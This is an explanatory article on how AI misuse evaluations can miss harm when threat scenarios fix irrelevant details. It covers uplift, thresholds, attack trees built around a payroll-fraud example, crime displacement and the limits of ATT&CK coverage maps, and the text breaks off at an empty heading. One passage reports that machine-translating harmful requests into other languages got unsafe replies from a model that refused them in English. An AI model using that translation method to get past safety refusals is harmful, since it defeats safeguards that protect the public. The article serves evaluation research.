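# Over-specified threat scenarios in AI safety testing

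## What is an over-specified threat scenario?

An over-specified threat scenario describes how someone might cause harm, but specifies details that the harm does not depend on. Developers and outside evaluators use threat scenarios to decide what to test before a model is released. If a scenario specifies the wrong details, a model can do badly on the test and look safe, yet still give useful help to an attacker who changes one small part of the plan and does the same damage.

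AI companies adapted the practice of writing threat scenarios from cybersecurity and national security, according to *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The vocabulary came from those fields too.

### From threat model to threshold

A threat model describes which actors could cause which harm with an AI system, and how. It is usually broad; a threat model for online fraud might cover bored teenagers, organised gangs and dozens of ways of taking money. A threat scenario is one concrete case within a threat model, with a specific actor, aim, setting and route (the sequence of steps from intent to harm).

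Once evaluators have a scenario, they can design an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. They can rarely test the dangerous act itself, such as defrauding a real company, so they use a proxy task, a safe or convenient substitute. To test for fraud, they might have the model write messages to the staff of an invented firm.

Evaluators often care less about what the model can do alone than about uplift, the increase in an actor's chance of success from using the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a fairly direct way to measure this. Evaluators give novices a simulated version of the core steps, let one group use the model, limit the other to ordinary resources, and compare their success rates. If 5 in 100 succeed without the model and 12 in 100 with it, the uplift is 7 percentage points.

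Someone then has to set a limit. Most companies do this with capability thresholds, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as the points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. A company could instead set a limit on the risk itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) treats capability as less direct than risk but easier to measure, and reports that capability thresholds are the most common choice for biological risks.

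Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* contains the whole chain. Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent, such as large-scale financial loss through fraud. It then describes scenarios that could cause them, such as a scam operation that automates choosing victims, messaging them and moving money. For each scenario, it names abilities that would enable it, such as running tens of thousands of realistic accounts with little human help, and designs evaluations around those abilities. If the model could "substantially contribute" to any scenario, Meta places it above a threshold and requires safeguards before deployment.

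Each step depends on the one before. If a route is missing from the scenarios, nobody lists the abilities it needs or writes a test for them. A model that helps on that route will stay under the threshold unless a test written for another purpose happens to detect those abilities.

### The payroll example

One real threat is an outsider who wants to divert a company's payroll. Microsoft has described a group that took over university employees' accounts and redirected their salaries. From March 2025, the group used 11 compromised accounts at three universities to send deceptive emails to nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities. Business email compromise, the wider category of scams, cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime.

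The scenario is too vague when stated only as "An outsider uses an AI model to steal a company's wages." This leaves out how skilled the outsider is, where the attempt begins, when it has failed, and what counts as help from the model. An evaluator can do very little with it, because almost any result would fit both the claim that the model is dangerous and the claim that it is not.

The same scenario can be stated too narrowly: "An amateur working alone uses the model to write one English email to an employee of a mid-sized company that runs its payroll on Workday. The employee gives away their sign-in details. The amateur signs in, changes the bank details and collects the employee's next salary." This version is easy to test because evaluators can have the model write the email, measure how many people fall for it, and set a pass mark.

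An attacker can also easily cause the same harm outside the scenario. Microsoft notes that the attacks it saw exploited no flaw in Workday and that similar techniques could work against any payroll provider, so naming the product adds nothing. Specifying the means of attack leaves a larger gap. Fortune (2020), reporting on the FBI's figures for the year before, described a scam in which HR receives an email, apparently from an employee, asking to change the deposit details before payday. The wages go to the wrong account without anyone stealing a password or signing in to anything. This is a substitute route, a different sequence of steps that leads to the same harm, and a test built around stolen sign-in details would miss it.

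The narrow version fixes details along at least six dimensions, and on every one of them a small change leaves the harm standing.

| Dimension | What the narrow version fixes | A change that leaves the harm intact |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One amateur, alone | Two amateurs working together |
| Aim | One employee's next salary | Several employees' salaries |
| Target | A mid-sized company using Workday | A company using another payroll product |
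| Means | Stolen sign-in details | A request to HR in the employee's name |
| Order of steps | Email, then sign-in, then new bank details | A start with sign-in details bought from another criminal |
| Test items | Emails in English | Emails in Hindi |

A scenario can be specific on one of these dimensions and open on another. One of Meta's biological scenarios concerns "small cells" of people with low or moderate skill who succeed at complex laboratory work, which is fairly precise about the actor but leaves the choice of weapon open. One of its cyber scenarios concerns software flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find. It is precise about the difficulty but doesn't specify who is looking for the flaws.

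Specifying even a few details produces many possible scenarios. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) crossed five levels of attacker with a list of target sectors and seven types of attack, which gave 560 possible scenarios for cybercrime alone. Many were implausible. Hobbyists, for example, do not usually attack well-guarded defence sites. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine scenarios in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They had also considered treating the attacker's intent and the target's level of defence as separate dimensions, but decided that the other choices already determined both.

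A scenario can contain a lot of detail without being over-specified. In the payroll case, it is useful to specify that the attacker is an outsider, because a payroll manager who already has the right to change bank details needs either no help from a model or a different kind of help. The attacker's skill matters too, because uplift depends on what the person could do beforehand. Sometimes a scenario should also specify the means. The Frontier Model Forum points out that testing whether a model helps someone build a weapon calls for a different evaluation from testing whether it helps someone steal one. Both tests are reasonable, but the first alone cannot show that the model does not help people get weapons.

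### Narrow scenarios, narrow tests and narrow conclusions

People confuse that last mistake with other kinds of narrowness. A narrow scenario describes one route. A narrow test examines only a small part of a scenario, which may itself be broad. For example, evaluators could adopt a payroll fraud scenario that allows any means, then test it with thirty requests for English emails. A narrow conclusion is a modest one, such as "the model wrote no convincing sign-in email in thirty attempts". That conclusion is fine, but evaluators go wrong if they broaden it to "the model gives no meaningful help with payroll fraud".

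A test scenario can be over-specified simply by being written in one language. In a small experiment, Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave an older open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 75 harmful requests from a standard English-language benchmark, then machine translations of the same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe replies to the English requests but 35 to the 375 translated ones. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the English test that the model refuses these requests in general.

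The exact rate deserves little weight because another AI model labelled the replies, no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones, and poor translation may account for part of the difference. The experiment is still good enough for its purpose here, which is to show that the gap can exist.

A test can also be narrow in what it measures. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, separates a model's knowledge, its resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of its answers, because each measure is misleading on its own. A model may know a great deal but refuse to share it, or refuse nearly every request but give usable help on the few it answers. A harmfulness score covers only the answers a model gives.

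### Showing danger and ruling it out

In the payroll case, a model is dangerous if there is some route by which the outsider can get the money with its help. One success proves this, but to prove that the model is safe in this respect, evaluators would have to show that the outsider fails on every route.

Suppose an outsider can choose among n routes, with chances of success p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. An outsider who picks the best route succeeds with a chance of max(p₁, …, pₙ). A test of the first route estimates only p₁, and the maximum is at least p₁ but may be far higher. If p₁ is 0.6, evaluators have found a serious problem. If p₁ is 0.02, they have learned almost nothing about the outsider's best chance, because it could be anywhere from 0.02 to 1.

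If every route passes through a step that the outsider cannot manage even with the model, failure at that step rules out every route. Evaluators call such a step a bottleneck. But calling a step a bottleneck is a claim about all routes, including those that nobody has thought of.

Barnett and Thiergart, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an early statement of the problem for AI in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They argued that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds. When a model completes a task, evaluators know it can do at least that much, but they learn much less when it fails. The proxy task may be too narrow, or the real world may allow approaches that nobody tested. The evaluators may also have failed to elicit the model's best performance.

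Their example of the second reason is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of a certain class of software flaws on one benchmark. When a team at Google gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. So even p₁ may be an underestimate, and a model that fails on the tested route could still succeed on it later.

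Barnett and Thiergart conceded that evaluators could in principle assess the misuse risk of an existing model, provided that they are better than the attackers at finding and exploiting routes to misuse. Evaluators can work with versions of the model that have no safety training, and they can train it further on the dangerous task. These advantages last only as long as attackers cannot get hold of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Barnett and Thiergart judged that evaluators could probably outdo amateurs but might not match a nation-state, and that evaluations at the time were very likely missing important routes. By this standard, the payroll outsider is one of the easier cases, so it is a fair test of whether an evaluation is any good.

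Researchers now widely accept that failing to find a problem in testing does not show that the problem is absent. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls this a commonplace and proves a formal version, in which behavioural testing can show that a model draws a distinction but cannot, without the model's cooperation, show that it lacks one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that failing to find risks does not mean they are low.

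How far a developer can rely on a negative result remains disputed. The Frontier Model Forum holds that evaluators can establish sufficiently low risk by showing that a key bottleneck would remain even if a model were widely available. But it acknowledges that experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, and that a model which fails one simulation might still pose risks in "slightly different scenarios". Meta intends its assessments to determine an upper bound on a model's risk before safeguards, but concedes in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat scenario. Meta's two statements are compatible only if the upper bound applies just to the scenarios on its list.

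### What precision buys

A precise scenario yields claims that can turn out to be wrong, which a vague one seldom does, so making scenarios vague does not solve these problems. Murray and colleagues observe in their methodology paper that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute, whereas anyone can compare a forecast of ten times the damage with the next year's losses. As a small check on their own process, they falsified three of twelve probability estimates, along with the reasoning, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three falsified estimates. The check involved only one reviewer and one set of estimates, but nobody could run it on a claim as vague as "AI may make fraud easier".

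Fixed details also make results comparable. The nine scenarios in Murray and colleagues' cyber report include two ransomware cases with the same attacker level and method, one aimed at small firms and the other at large firms. Because only the size of the victim differs, the pair can help show whether AI lets the same criminals take on bigger and better-defended targets. If the other details were left open, it would be unclear what caused a difference in results.

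Narrow tests also take less time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that large studies with human participants can take months, while new models arrive far faster. It proposes estimating uplift from benchmark scores and saving human trials for spot checks and cases where the estimate crosses a preset limit. A developer that tried to run a full human trial of every payroll route for every model would probably finish none of them in time.

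Making a threat scenario more precise has a drawback even when evaluators do it well. Murray and colleagues found that experts asked a broad question, such as whether an attacker will get into a network at all, can draw on everything they know about how such attempts turn out. When the question is broken into specific steps, the experts have to commit to particular paths, and the model built from their answers will miss some of the ways a real attacker could succeed.

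## How does a test of one route miss the others?

Laying out the routes together and assigning numbers to them helps show how much a test of one route can miss. Security engineers do this with attack trees, diagrams that split an attacker's goal into alternative routes and required steps.

### How attack trees work

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with a safe. The goal, opening the safe, is at the top of the tree. Below it are four ways to get there: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. The goal is an OR node because any one of these is enough. Other parts of the tree have AND nodes, where the attacker needs every step. For example, to overhear the combination, an attacker has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

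The analyst then gives each step at the bottom of the tree a value and passes the values upward. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, and an AND node takes the sum of its children, since the attacker has to pay for every step. If the values are probabilities and the steps are independent, an AND node takes the product of its children, so two steps that each work half the time will both work a quarter of the time. An OR node takes the highest probability among its children if the attacker gets only one try, or the probability that at least one child works if the attacker can try each of them.

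Schneier also attached yes-or-no properties to the steps, such as whether they need special equipment or break the law, so that he could look for, say, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment. Which branches matter then depends on the attacker. Graduate students probing a system for fun will not usually bribe anyone, but organised criminals might. Fixing the actor in a threat scenario therefore removes only branches that actor would never use, whereas fixing the means can remove branches the actor would be willing to use.

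Schneier's second example was PGP, a program for encrypting email. People at the time worried about whether to use 1,024-bit or 2,048-bit keys. The choice hardly matters on the tree, because recording what the victim types is much easier than breaking either key. Someone who tested only the encryption could get an accurate result and still learn almost nothing about whether an attacker can read the email.

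Security researchers have since produced many variants. In *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer counted more than 30 methods that use trees or similar graphs.

The idea is older than computer security. Engineers had long used fault trees, which are diagrams with an accident at the top and the failures that could cause it below. Rausand (2005) traces them to Bell Telephone Laboratories, which used one in 1962 to analyse the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a 1975 study of nuclear reactors as the first large-scale use. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency avoided such work until after the Challenger accident in 1986 because an early calculation had given an unacceptably low chance of mission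 success.

IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* defines a minimal cut set as a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the event at the top of the tree. In an attack tree, a minimal cut set is a complete route with no unnecessary steps. A defender has to block at least one step in every minimal cut set to stop every attack on the tree. To rule out danger, evaluators likewise have to show that every set has a blocked step, and a test of one route covers only one set.

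The two kinds of tree differ because an attacker who fails on one branch may well try the next, whereas a broken valve doesn't look for another way to cause an accident.

### The payroll tree

Suppose an outsider who wants to divert a company's payroll has three routes. The figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

- **Route A:** steal an employee's sign-in details. This works 10% of the time.
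- **Route B:** exploit a flaw in the payroll software. The outsider finds a usable flaw 10% of the time and, having found one, manages to use it 40% of the time, so the route works 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of the time.
- **Route C:** bribe someone in the payroll department. This works 2% of the time.

A new AI model that is good at finding software flaws now helps the outsider find one 50% of the time instead of 10%. It doesn't affect any other step, so Route B now works 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time.

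| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Route A: stolen sign-in details | 10% | 10% |
| Route B: software flaw | 4% | 20% |
| Route C: bribed insider | 2% | 2% |
| Best single route | 10% | 20% |
| At least one success, if the outsider tries all three | 15.3% | 29.4% |

The last row assumes that the three attempts are independent. Without the model, the chance that all three fail is 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.98 = 0.847, so at least one succeeds 15.3% of the time. With the model, the 0.96 drops to 0.80, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 29.4%.

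Evaluators who tested only route A would find a 10% success rate both with and without the model. They would conclude that the model gives no uplift, which is true for route A, but they would miss that the model has doubled the outsider's best chance of success.

Testing the right route isn't always enough either. Evaluators who tested only the second half of route B, by giving people a known flaw and checking whether they could use it, would get 40% both times.

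A test of one route can also exaggerate how much a model helps an attacker. Route B became five times as likely to succeed, a gain of 16 percentage points, but the outsider's best chance of success rose by only 10 points because route A was already available. The uplift that matters is the change in what the attacker can achieve overall, which also depends on the routes the model does not affect.

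Before the model arrived, route A was the obvious one to test because it was the outsider's best option and probably the most common in past cases. Past frequency is a normal criterion for choosing scenarios. Murray and colleagues' criteria for the nine scenarios in their cyber report included past frequency and an expectation that AI would help. But a model that makes an unpopular route much easier can change which route is best, and records of past attacks won't show this until attackers have noticed.

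Some published threat models cover a single route. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, praises one developer for publishing its risk model for biological and chemical weapons but objects that the model covers "only one pathway" to harm.

### A step that every route shares

So far the outsider has won as soon as the wages are diverted. In practice, they also have to move the money out before the company or the bank gets it back. The full tree looks like this:

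- Steal the payroll (AND)
  - Redirect the wages (OR)
    - Route A: use stolen sign-in details
    - Route B: find a software flaw and use it (AND)
    - Route C: bribe an insider
  - Move the money out

The last step belongs to every minimal cut set, so every route depends on it. If the outsider manages that step half the time, every figure in the table halves, and the best route succeeds 5% of the time without the model and 10% with it.

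A different model might help only with moving the money, raising that step's chance of success from 50% to 80%. The overall chance of success would then rise from 5% to 8% for route A, from 2% to 3.2% for route B and from 1% to 1.6% for route C. Evaluators who tested this last step would detect the increase without knowing which route the outsider prefers.

Failure at a shared step is even more informative. If the outsider can move the money only 3% of the time with the best available help, no route on the tree can succeed more than 3% of the time, however good the model is at finding flaws. The same limit applies to routes nobody has drawn, as long as they end in the same step. But it assumes a single attempt. An outsider with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 26% of the time.

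Testing only a shared step can miss help that the model gives with other steps. In the original example, the model helps only with finding flaws, so the chance of completing the last step stays at 50%. Evaluators who tested only that last step would find no uplift, although the outsider's best chance of success had doubled from 5% to 10%. They could correctly conclude that this chance is at most 50%, but that limit is not very reassuring.

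*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends prioritizing abilities that are critical bottlenecks for attackers. Its main example, software developers who might attack the power station or similar site where they work, shows how much a bottleneck depends on the attacker. These developers already know the site, so researching it from outside is not a critical ability for them, though it could be the hardest part for a stranger.

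Attackers can also pay someone else to deal with a bottleneck. In one of Murray and colleagues' scenarios, criminals steal sign-in details and finish their part by selling them. An outsider targeting a company's payroll who did the same would never have to move the company's money, and the buyer might be very good at it. A step that reliably stops one amateur may therefore not stop two criminals who trade with each other.

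### Do attackers switch routes?

Guarding one route can lower an attacker's best chance of success only to that of the next-best route. Suppose the company makes stolen sign-in details almost useless, so that the chance of success by route A, again leaving aside the last step, falls from 10% to 1%. The outsider's best chance without the model falls only to 4%, because route B is still open, and the best chance with the model stays at 20%.

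The same is true of costs in Schneier's safe example. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner raises that person's pay so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest such attack becomes hiring someone to threaten them, which costs $60,000.

Both calculations assume that attackers know their options and switch to the best one. Criminologists have studied whether offenders do this, and call the switch displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* distinguishes changes of time, place, target, type of offence and tactics. Tactical displacement, in which offenders change their methods, is the closest to switching to a substitute route.

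Payment cards look like a clear case. Between 2015 and 2016, chip cards' share of the value of in-person card payments in the United States rose from 3.2% to 26.4%, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). Over the same year, the Federal Reserve's survey of card networks found that fraud on in-person payments fell from 12.17 to 9.34 cents per $100 spent, while fraud on remote payments rose from 15.45 to 18.71 cents. American Banker's *Noncash payments fraud is on the rise* reported that the overall rate was nearly flat. These figures don't track individual criminals, so they cannot prove that the people who had been copying cards moved online. But anyone who measured only in-person fraud would have been much too optimistic about card fraud overall.

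Airport security produced a similar pattern. US airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and an early study by William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) also examined other kinds of attack, using data from 1968 to 1988, and found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the shift from hijackings to other complex attacks as one for one.

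*The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, a later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), found a similar pattern. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates prevention programmes, reports that the review's five airport studies showed about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 7 more attacks of other kinds. The total did not change by a statistically significant amount, but this doesn't establish that the net effect was zero, and the data are old. Evidence on terrorism is also thin in general. Lum and colleagues searched more than 20,000 studies and found only seven with even moderately rigorous evaluations of counterterrorism programmes.

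Displacement is much less common in ordinary crime. The same policing centre's *The Evidence on Displacement* covers 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. Researchers found signs of displacement in 26% of their checks and the opposite in 27%, where crime also fell in places or ways that the measure had not targeted. They found signs of tactical displacement in 11 of 49 checks (22%). In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison of gains and losses, when crime moved to other places, the increase there was usually smaller than the original reduction. The more recent *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews and similarly found no substantial displacement to nearby areas.

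Even offenders who want money do not always switch to another crime when one becomes harder. When Sweden introduced new identity checks, cheque fraud fell sharply, and researchers found no sign that offenders had turned to plausible alternative crimes.

These figures are rough. In *Appendix A*, the centre warns that many of the studies had designs too weak for confident conclusions. It adds that displacement can be hard to detect, for example when offenders move to internet fraud, so the true rate may be higher.

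For AI, the centre's explanation of why displacement varies matters more than the average rate. Opportunistic offenders often give up when a crime becomes harder. Career criminals and people who want money, like the payroll outsider, are more likely to look for another way, but they too tend to stay with methods they know because learning a new one takes time and effort. An AI model could make an unfamiliar method much quicker to learn, which would weaken one of the main limits on displacement. The older crime studies could not test this, but it is a good reason to expect more switching among attackers who have a capable model than the 22% figure suggests.

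Sometimes the route changes because different people take part. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* describes a study of the port of Rotterdam, where employees became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port tightened its security. They bypassed checks or supplied information and access cards. In the payroll tree, this would be a move to route C.

### Using trees to model AI misuse

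Murray and colleagues decided against building full attack trees for their 2025 cyber report. A detailed tree has to describe a specific network, and no single network can represent all the others. Data at that level of detail are scarce, and experts might have had to estimate an impossible number of values.

They settled on a simpler structure, in which each scenario is a chain of up to 14 broad stages taken from a public table of attack techniques. The attacker has to get through every stage, so the chain amounts to one long AND node. Some stages allow alternatives, using an OR node where the attacker can try every technique and a "CHOICE" node where the attacker can try only one. The last two rows of the payroll table differ in the same way.

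Even the simpler version required each expert to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single scenario, ransomware against small firms. Nine human experts did this, and the team used AI models to simulate experts for the other eight scenarios. With the AI systems of late 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated ones, in places by more than a factor of ten.

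Murray and colleagues split the change in risk in each scenario into four parts: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. No part dominated across scenarios, and one that drove the increase in one scenario could be unimportant in another, or even reduce the risk. If this is roughly right, even a careful result for one scenario is a poor guide to the risk in another.

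The models still contain very few alternative routes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they left out multiple attack paths to keep the work manageable and often narrowed a scenario to make its estimates more accurate. For the criminals who sell sign-in details, they modelled only one of the ways a buyer might use those details, ransomware.

### Where the numbers can go wrong

The probabilities in a tree are often little better than guesses, and the conclusion can depend on a single one. In the payroll example, if the outsider can use a flaw only 10% of the time after finding it, instead of 40%, route B rises from 1% to only 5% with the model. Route A remains the best at 10%, and the alarming result disappears. Experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper doubted that more detailed models were worth having when the data are this poor, and the paper warns that the extra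 detail can give a false sense of accuracy.

Most current models also assume that the steps in a route are independent, and Jackson and colleagues say that modelers rarely justify this assumption. An AI model that is good at finding flaws is probably also good at using them. If this correlation raised the chance of success at the second step of route B from 40% to 60%, the route would succeed 30% of the time, not 20%. Analysts could try to estimate the correlation between every pair of steps, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five steps to 45 for ten.

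Routes can also depend on each other. How careful a company's staff are may determine whether all three payroll routes work or none do. The chance that at least one route works could be anywhere from 20% to 32%, depending on how the successes overlap. The 29.4% figure is correct only if the routes are independent.

A tree also describes a threat at a single point in time. Jackson and colleagues note that attackers and defenders react to each other during an attack that may last for weeks, and that both change their methods from month to month. Analysts can model these reactions, but they have to guess more values to do so.

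The most serious problem is that a tree contains only the routes its author thought of. The payroll tree, for example, has no branch for the fake request to HR. If that worked 25% of the time with the model's help, it would be the outsider's best route, and every total in the table would be too low. The workshop experts said that many AI risk models likewise give a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. A lower bound is good enough for comparing defences, but much less useful for showing that a system is safe. Schneier advised handing the tree to someone else, letting them add whatever they could think of, and repeating the process over several months if necessary. He accepted that he could always have forgotten an attack.

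## Does a table of known techniques solve the problem?

One way to find attacks missing from a tree is to check it against a technique matrix, a table of known attack techniques grouped by the attacker's immediate purpose. The best known is ATT&CK, maintained by the US nonprofit research organisation MITRE. Murray and colleagues took the stages of their cyber scenarios from it. Such a table helps, but it has also encouraged people to mistake the share of the table they have filled in for the share of attacks they would stop.

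### How ATT&CK and ATLAS work

Each column of ATT&CK is a tactic, the attacker's immediate purpose, such as getting into a network or taking data out of it. The entries in a column are techniques for achieving that purpose, and many divide into more specific sub-techniques. Phishing, for example, is a technique for getting in, and sending a malicious attachment to a chosen person is one of its sub-techniques. Procedures, the level below, are the specific things a known group did with particular tools. MITRE derives the entries from procedures, so an entry normally reflects something real attackers have done.

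The current version, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its main table (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Separate tables cover mobile phones and industrial control systems. MITRE sometimes changes the tactics too. In April it split "defense evasion" into "stealth" and "defense impairment" (April release notes in MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). A coverage figure therefore means little without a version number. A product that detected 105 techniques would cover 55% of the 191 in version 11, but only 46% of the 227 in the current version.

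MITRE's ATLAS uses the same form for attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data or copying a model by sending it many queries. It grew from 66 techniques in the September 2025 release (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) to roughly 101, under 16 tactics, in the May 2026 release (CyberDefenders, *MITRE ATLAS*). MITRE (2026) has since published release 2026.07. ATT&CK is usually more relevant to misuse of AI, because an outsider who uses a model to steal wages, for example, is attacking the company rather than the model.

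### How a team makes a coverage map

A security team usually starts with ATT&CK Navigator, a tool that displays the ATT&CK table and lets the team colour each technique it has a way of detecting. *Defenses in Summary*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, advises teams to record their priorities there too, and to test their defences regularly with libraries of simulated attacks such as Atomic Red Team. The tests show which of the coloured techniques the team can actually detect. The team then ranks the gaps and works through them. SANS, a security training organisation, offers a scorecard that separately grades the quality of the data, what the team can see in it, and what the team detects, since a team can be good at one and poor at another.

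*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) shows what the ranking step can produce. The study ranked 333 techniques and sub-techniques relevant to healthcare and put 42 in its top tier. Sigma, a public collection of detection rules, had rules for 12 of the 42 (29%), and Atomic Red Team had tests for 43% of them. A hospital could use the existing Sigma rules straight away, and the other 30 techniques became a list of rules to write.

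AI evaluators can make the same kind of map by colouring each technique they have tested a model on, but a coloured cell then means only that somebody ran a test.

### Why 80% coverage may not stop 80% of attacks

Suppose a company faces 100 attempts to steal from its payroll, and each attempt depends on one of five techniques. Within each technique, attackers use the known variants equally often. All the figures are invented.

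| Technique | Attempts | Known variants | Variants detected | Marked as covered | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake sign-in page | 40 | 4 | 1 | Yes | 10 |
| Password guessing | 10 | 2 | 2 | Yes | 10 |
| Malicious attachment | 10 | 5 | 2 | Yes | 4 |
| Flaw in payroll software | 10 | 5 | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| Fake request to HR | 30 | 3 | 0 | No | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **19** | **6** | **4 of 5** | **26** |

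The company has covered four of the five techniques, so its map is 80% full. But attackers use the uncovered technique in 30 of the 100 attempts, and the company catches only 26 of the other 70 because it detects only some variants of most techniques. If attackers learn that fake requests to HR get through, they can all switch to those, and the company will catch nobody even though its map is still 80% full.

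Real techniques have many variants. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) gives the example of an attacker who schedules a program to run on a Windows computer. The attacker can use the command line, use a scripting tool or edit the system's settings directly, and a rule that detects one of these methods may miss the others. Feffer, who works at MITRE's centre, proposes that teams report "implementation coverage". A team whose rules detect two of a technique's eight known variants would report 2/8 instead of a green cell on the heatmap.

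Attackers also use some techniques far more often than others. *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2022) found that only 44 of the 188 techniques then listed were used by at least 10% of attackers.

A coverage figure can also be too pessimistic. Most attacks take several steps, and a defender may need to notice only one of them. If an attack has five steps and the defender has an independent 30% chance of noticing each, the defender will notice at least one 83% of the time. But an attacker who can find five unwatched steps will still get through, however many other techniques the defender watches for.

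### What studies of security products found

In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined 2,251 detection rules from three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as of October 2022. Each product had at least one rule for 48% to 55% of ATT&CK techniques. The vendors rated many of those rules low or medium risk, and analysts are less likely to act on such rules. When the researchers counted only rules rated high risk or above, Splunk's coverage fell from 52% to 25% and Elastic's from 48% to 26%.

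All three products lacked rules for the same 53 techniques. The researchers read MITRE's descriptions of them and found an understandable reason for nearly every gap. Twenty-one of the techniques had no effective means of detection. Others happen outside what the products monitor, as when an attacker reads about a company on social media. A product that covered all 53 might well be worse, because it would overwhelm its users with false alarms.

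The public Sigma collection did better, with rules for 79% of techniques, whereas the healthcare study found 29% coverage among its priority techniques. The two studies used different versions of the table and counted sub-techniques differently, so the exact gap isn't reliable. Still, high overall coverage doesn't guarantee good coverage of the techniques that matter to a particular defender.

Vendors also disagree about which cell a rule belongs in. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, for which at least two of the three products had dedicated rules. For 19 of them, no two products had any technique label in common, and the labels matched completely for only one. In one case, Elastic and Splunk had almost the same rule for the same command, but Elastic put it under controlling a hacked machine and Splunk put it under stealing data. The researchers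 thought both labels were reasonable, but two companies with nearly identical protection could still end up with different maps.

A rule can also get weaker after a team has marked its technique as covered in the table, even though the rule's technique label stays the same. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its authors add exceptions, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that these exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of rules.

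The best evidence on variants comes from MITRE's evaluations of security products. MITRE re-enacts the attacks of a known group and publishes what each product detected at each step. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first four rounds. In the 2020 round, every product detected the technique "archive collected data", in which an attacker bundles up files before stealing them. In the 2022 round, only one product out of 30 did. Products were generally improving over this period, so it is unlikely that the other 29 had become so much worse at detecting this one technique. Shen and colleagues concluded that the same technique can involve completely different procedures and that techniques are too coarse a unit for measuring coverage.

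### How vendors presented the results

CrowdStrike said it had detected 100% of the 20 steps in the 2020 round. Those steps contained 174 substeps, and according to Shen and colleagues, CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of them and recorded another 88 without raising an alarm. That leaves 64 substeps, or 37%, on which it raised alarms. Both percentages can be true if a step counts as detected whenever the product records anything within it. Other vendors had similar results.

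Virkud and colleagues found 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising, 12 of which cited their performance in MITRE's evaluations. A firm that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers often chose products this way and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". In its guidance, MITRE warns against treating the table as a checklist and shouting "Bingo" when a technique is covered. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* more usefully advises buyers to look in the results for each tool's weakest areas and cover those with something else.

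### Which stages are thin for AI?

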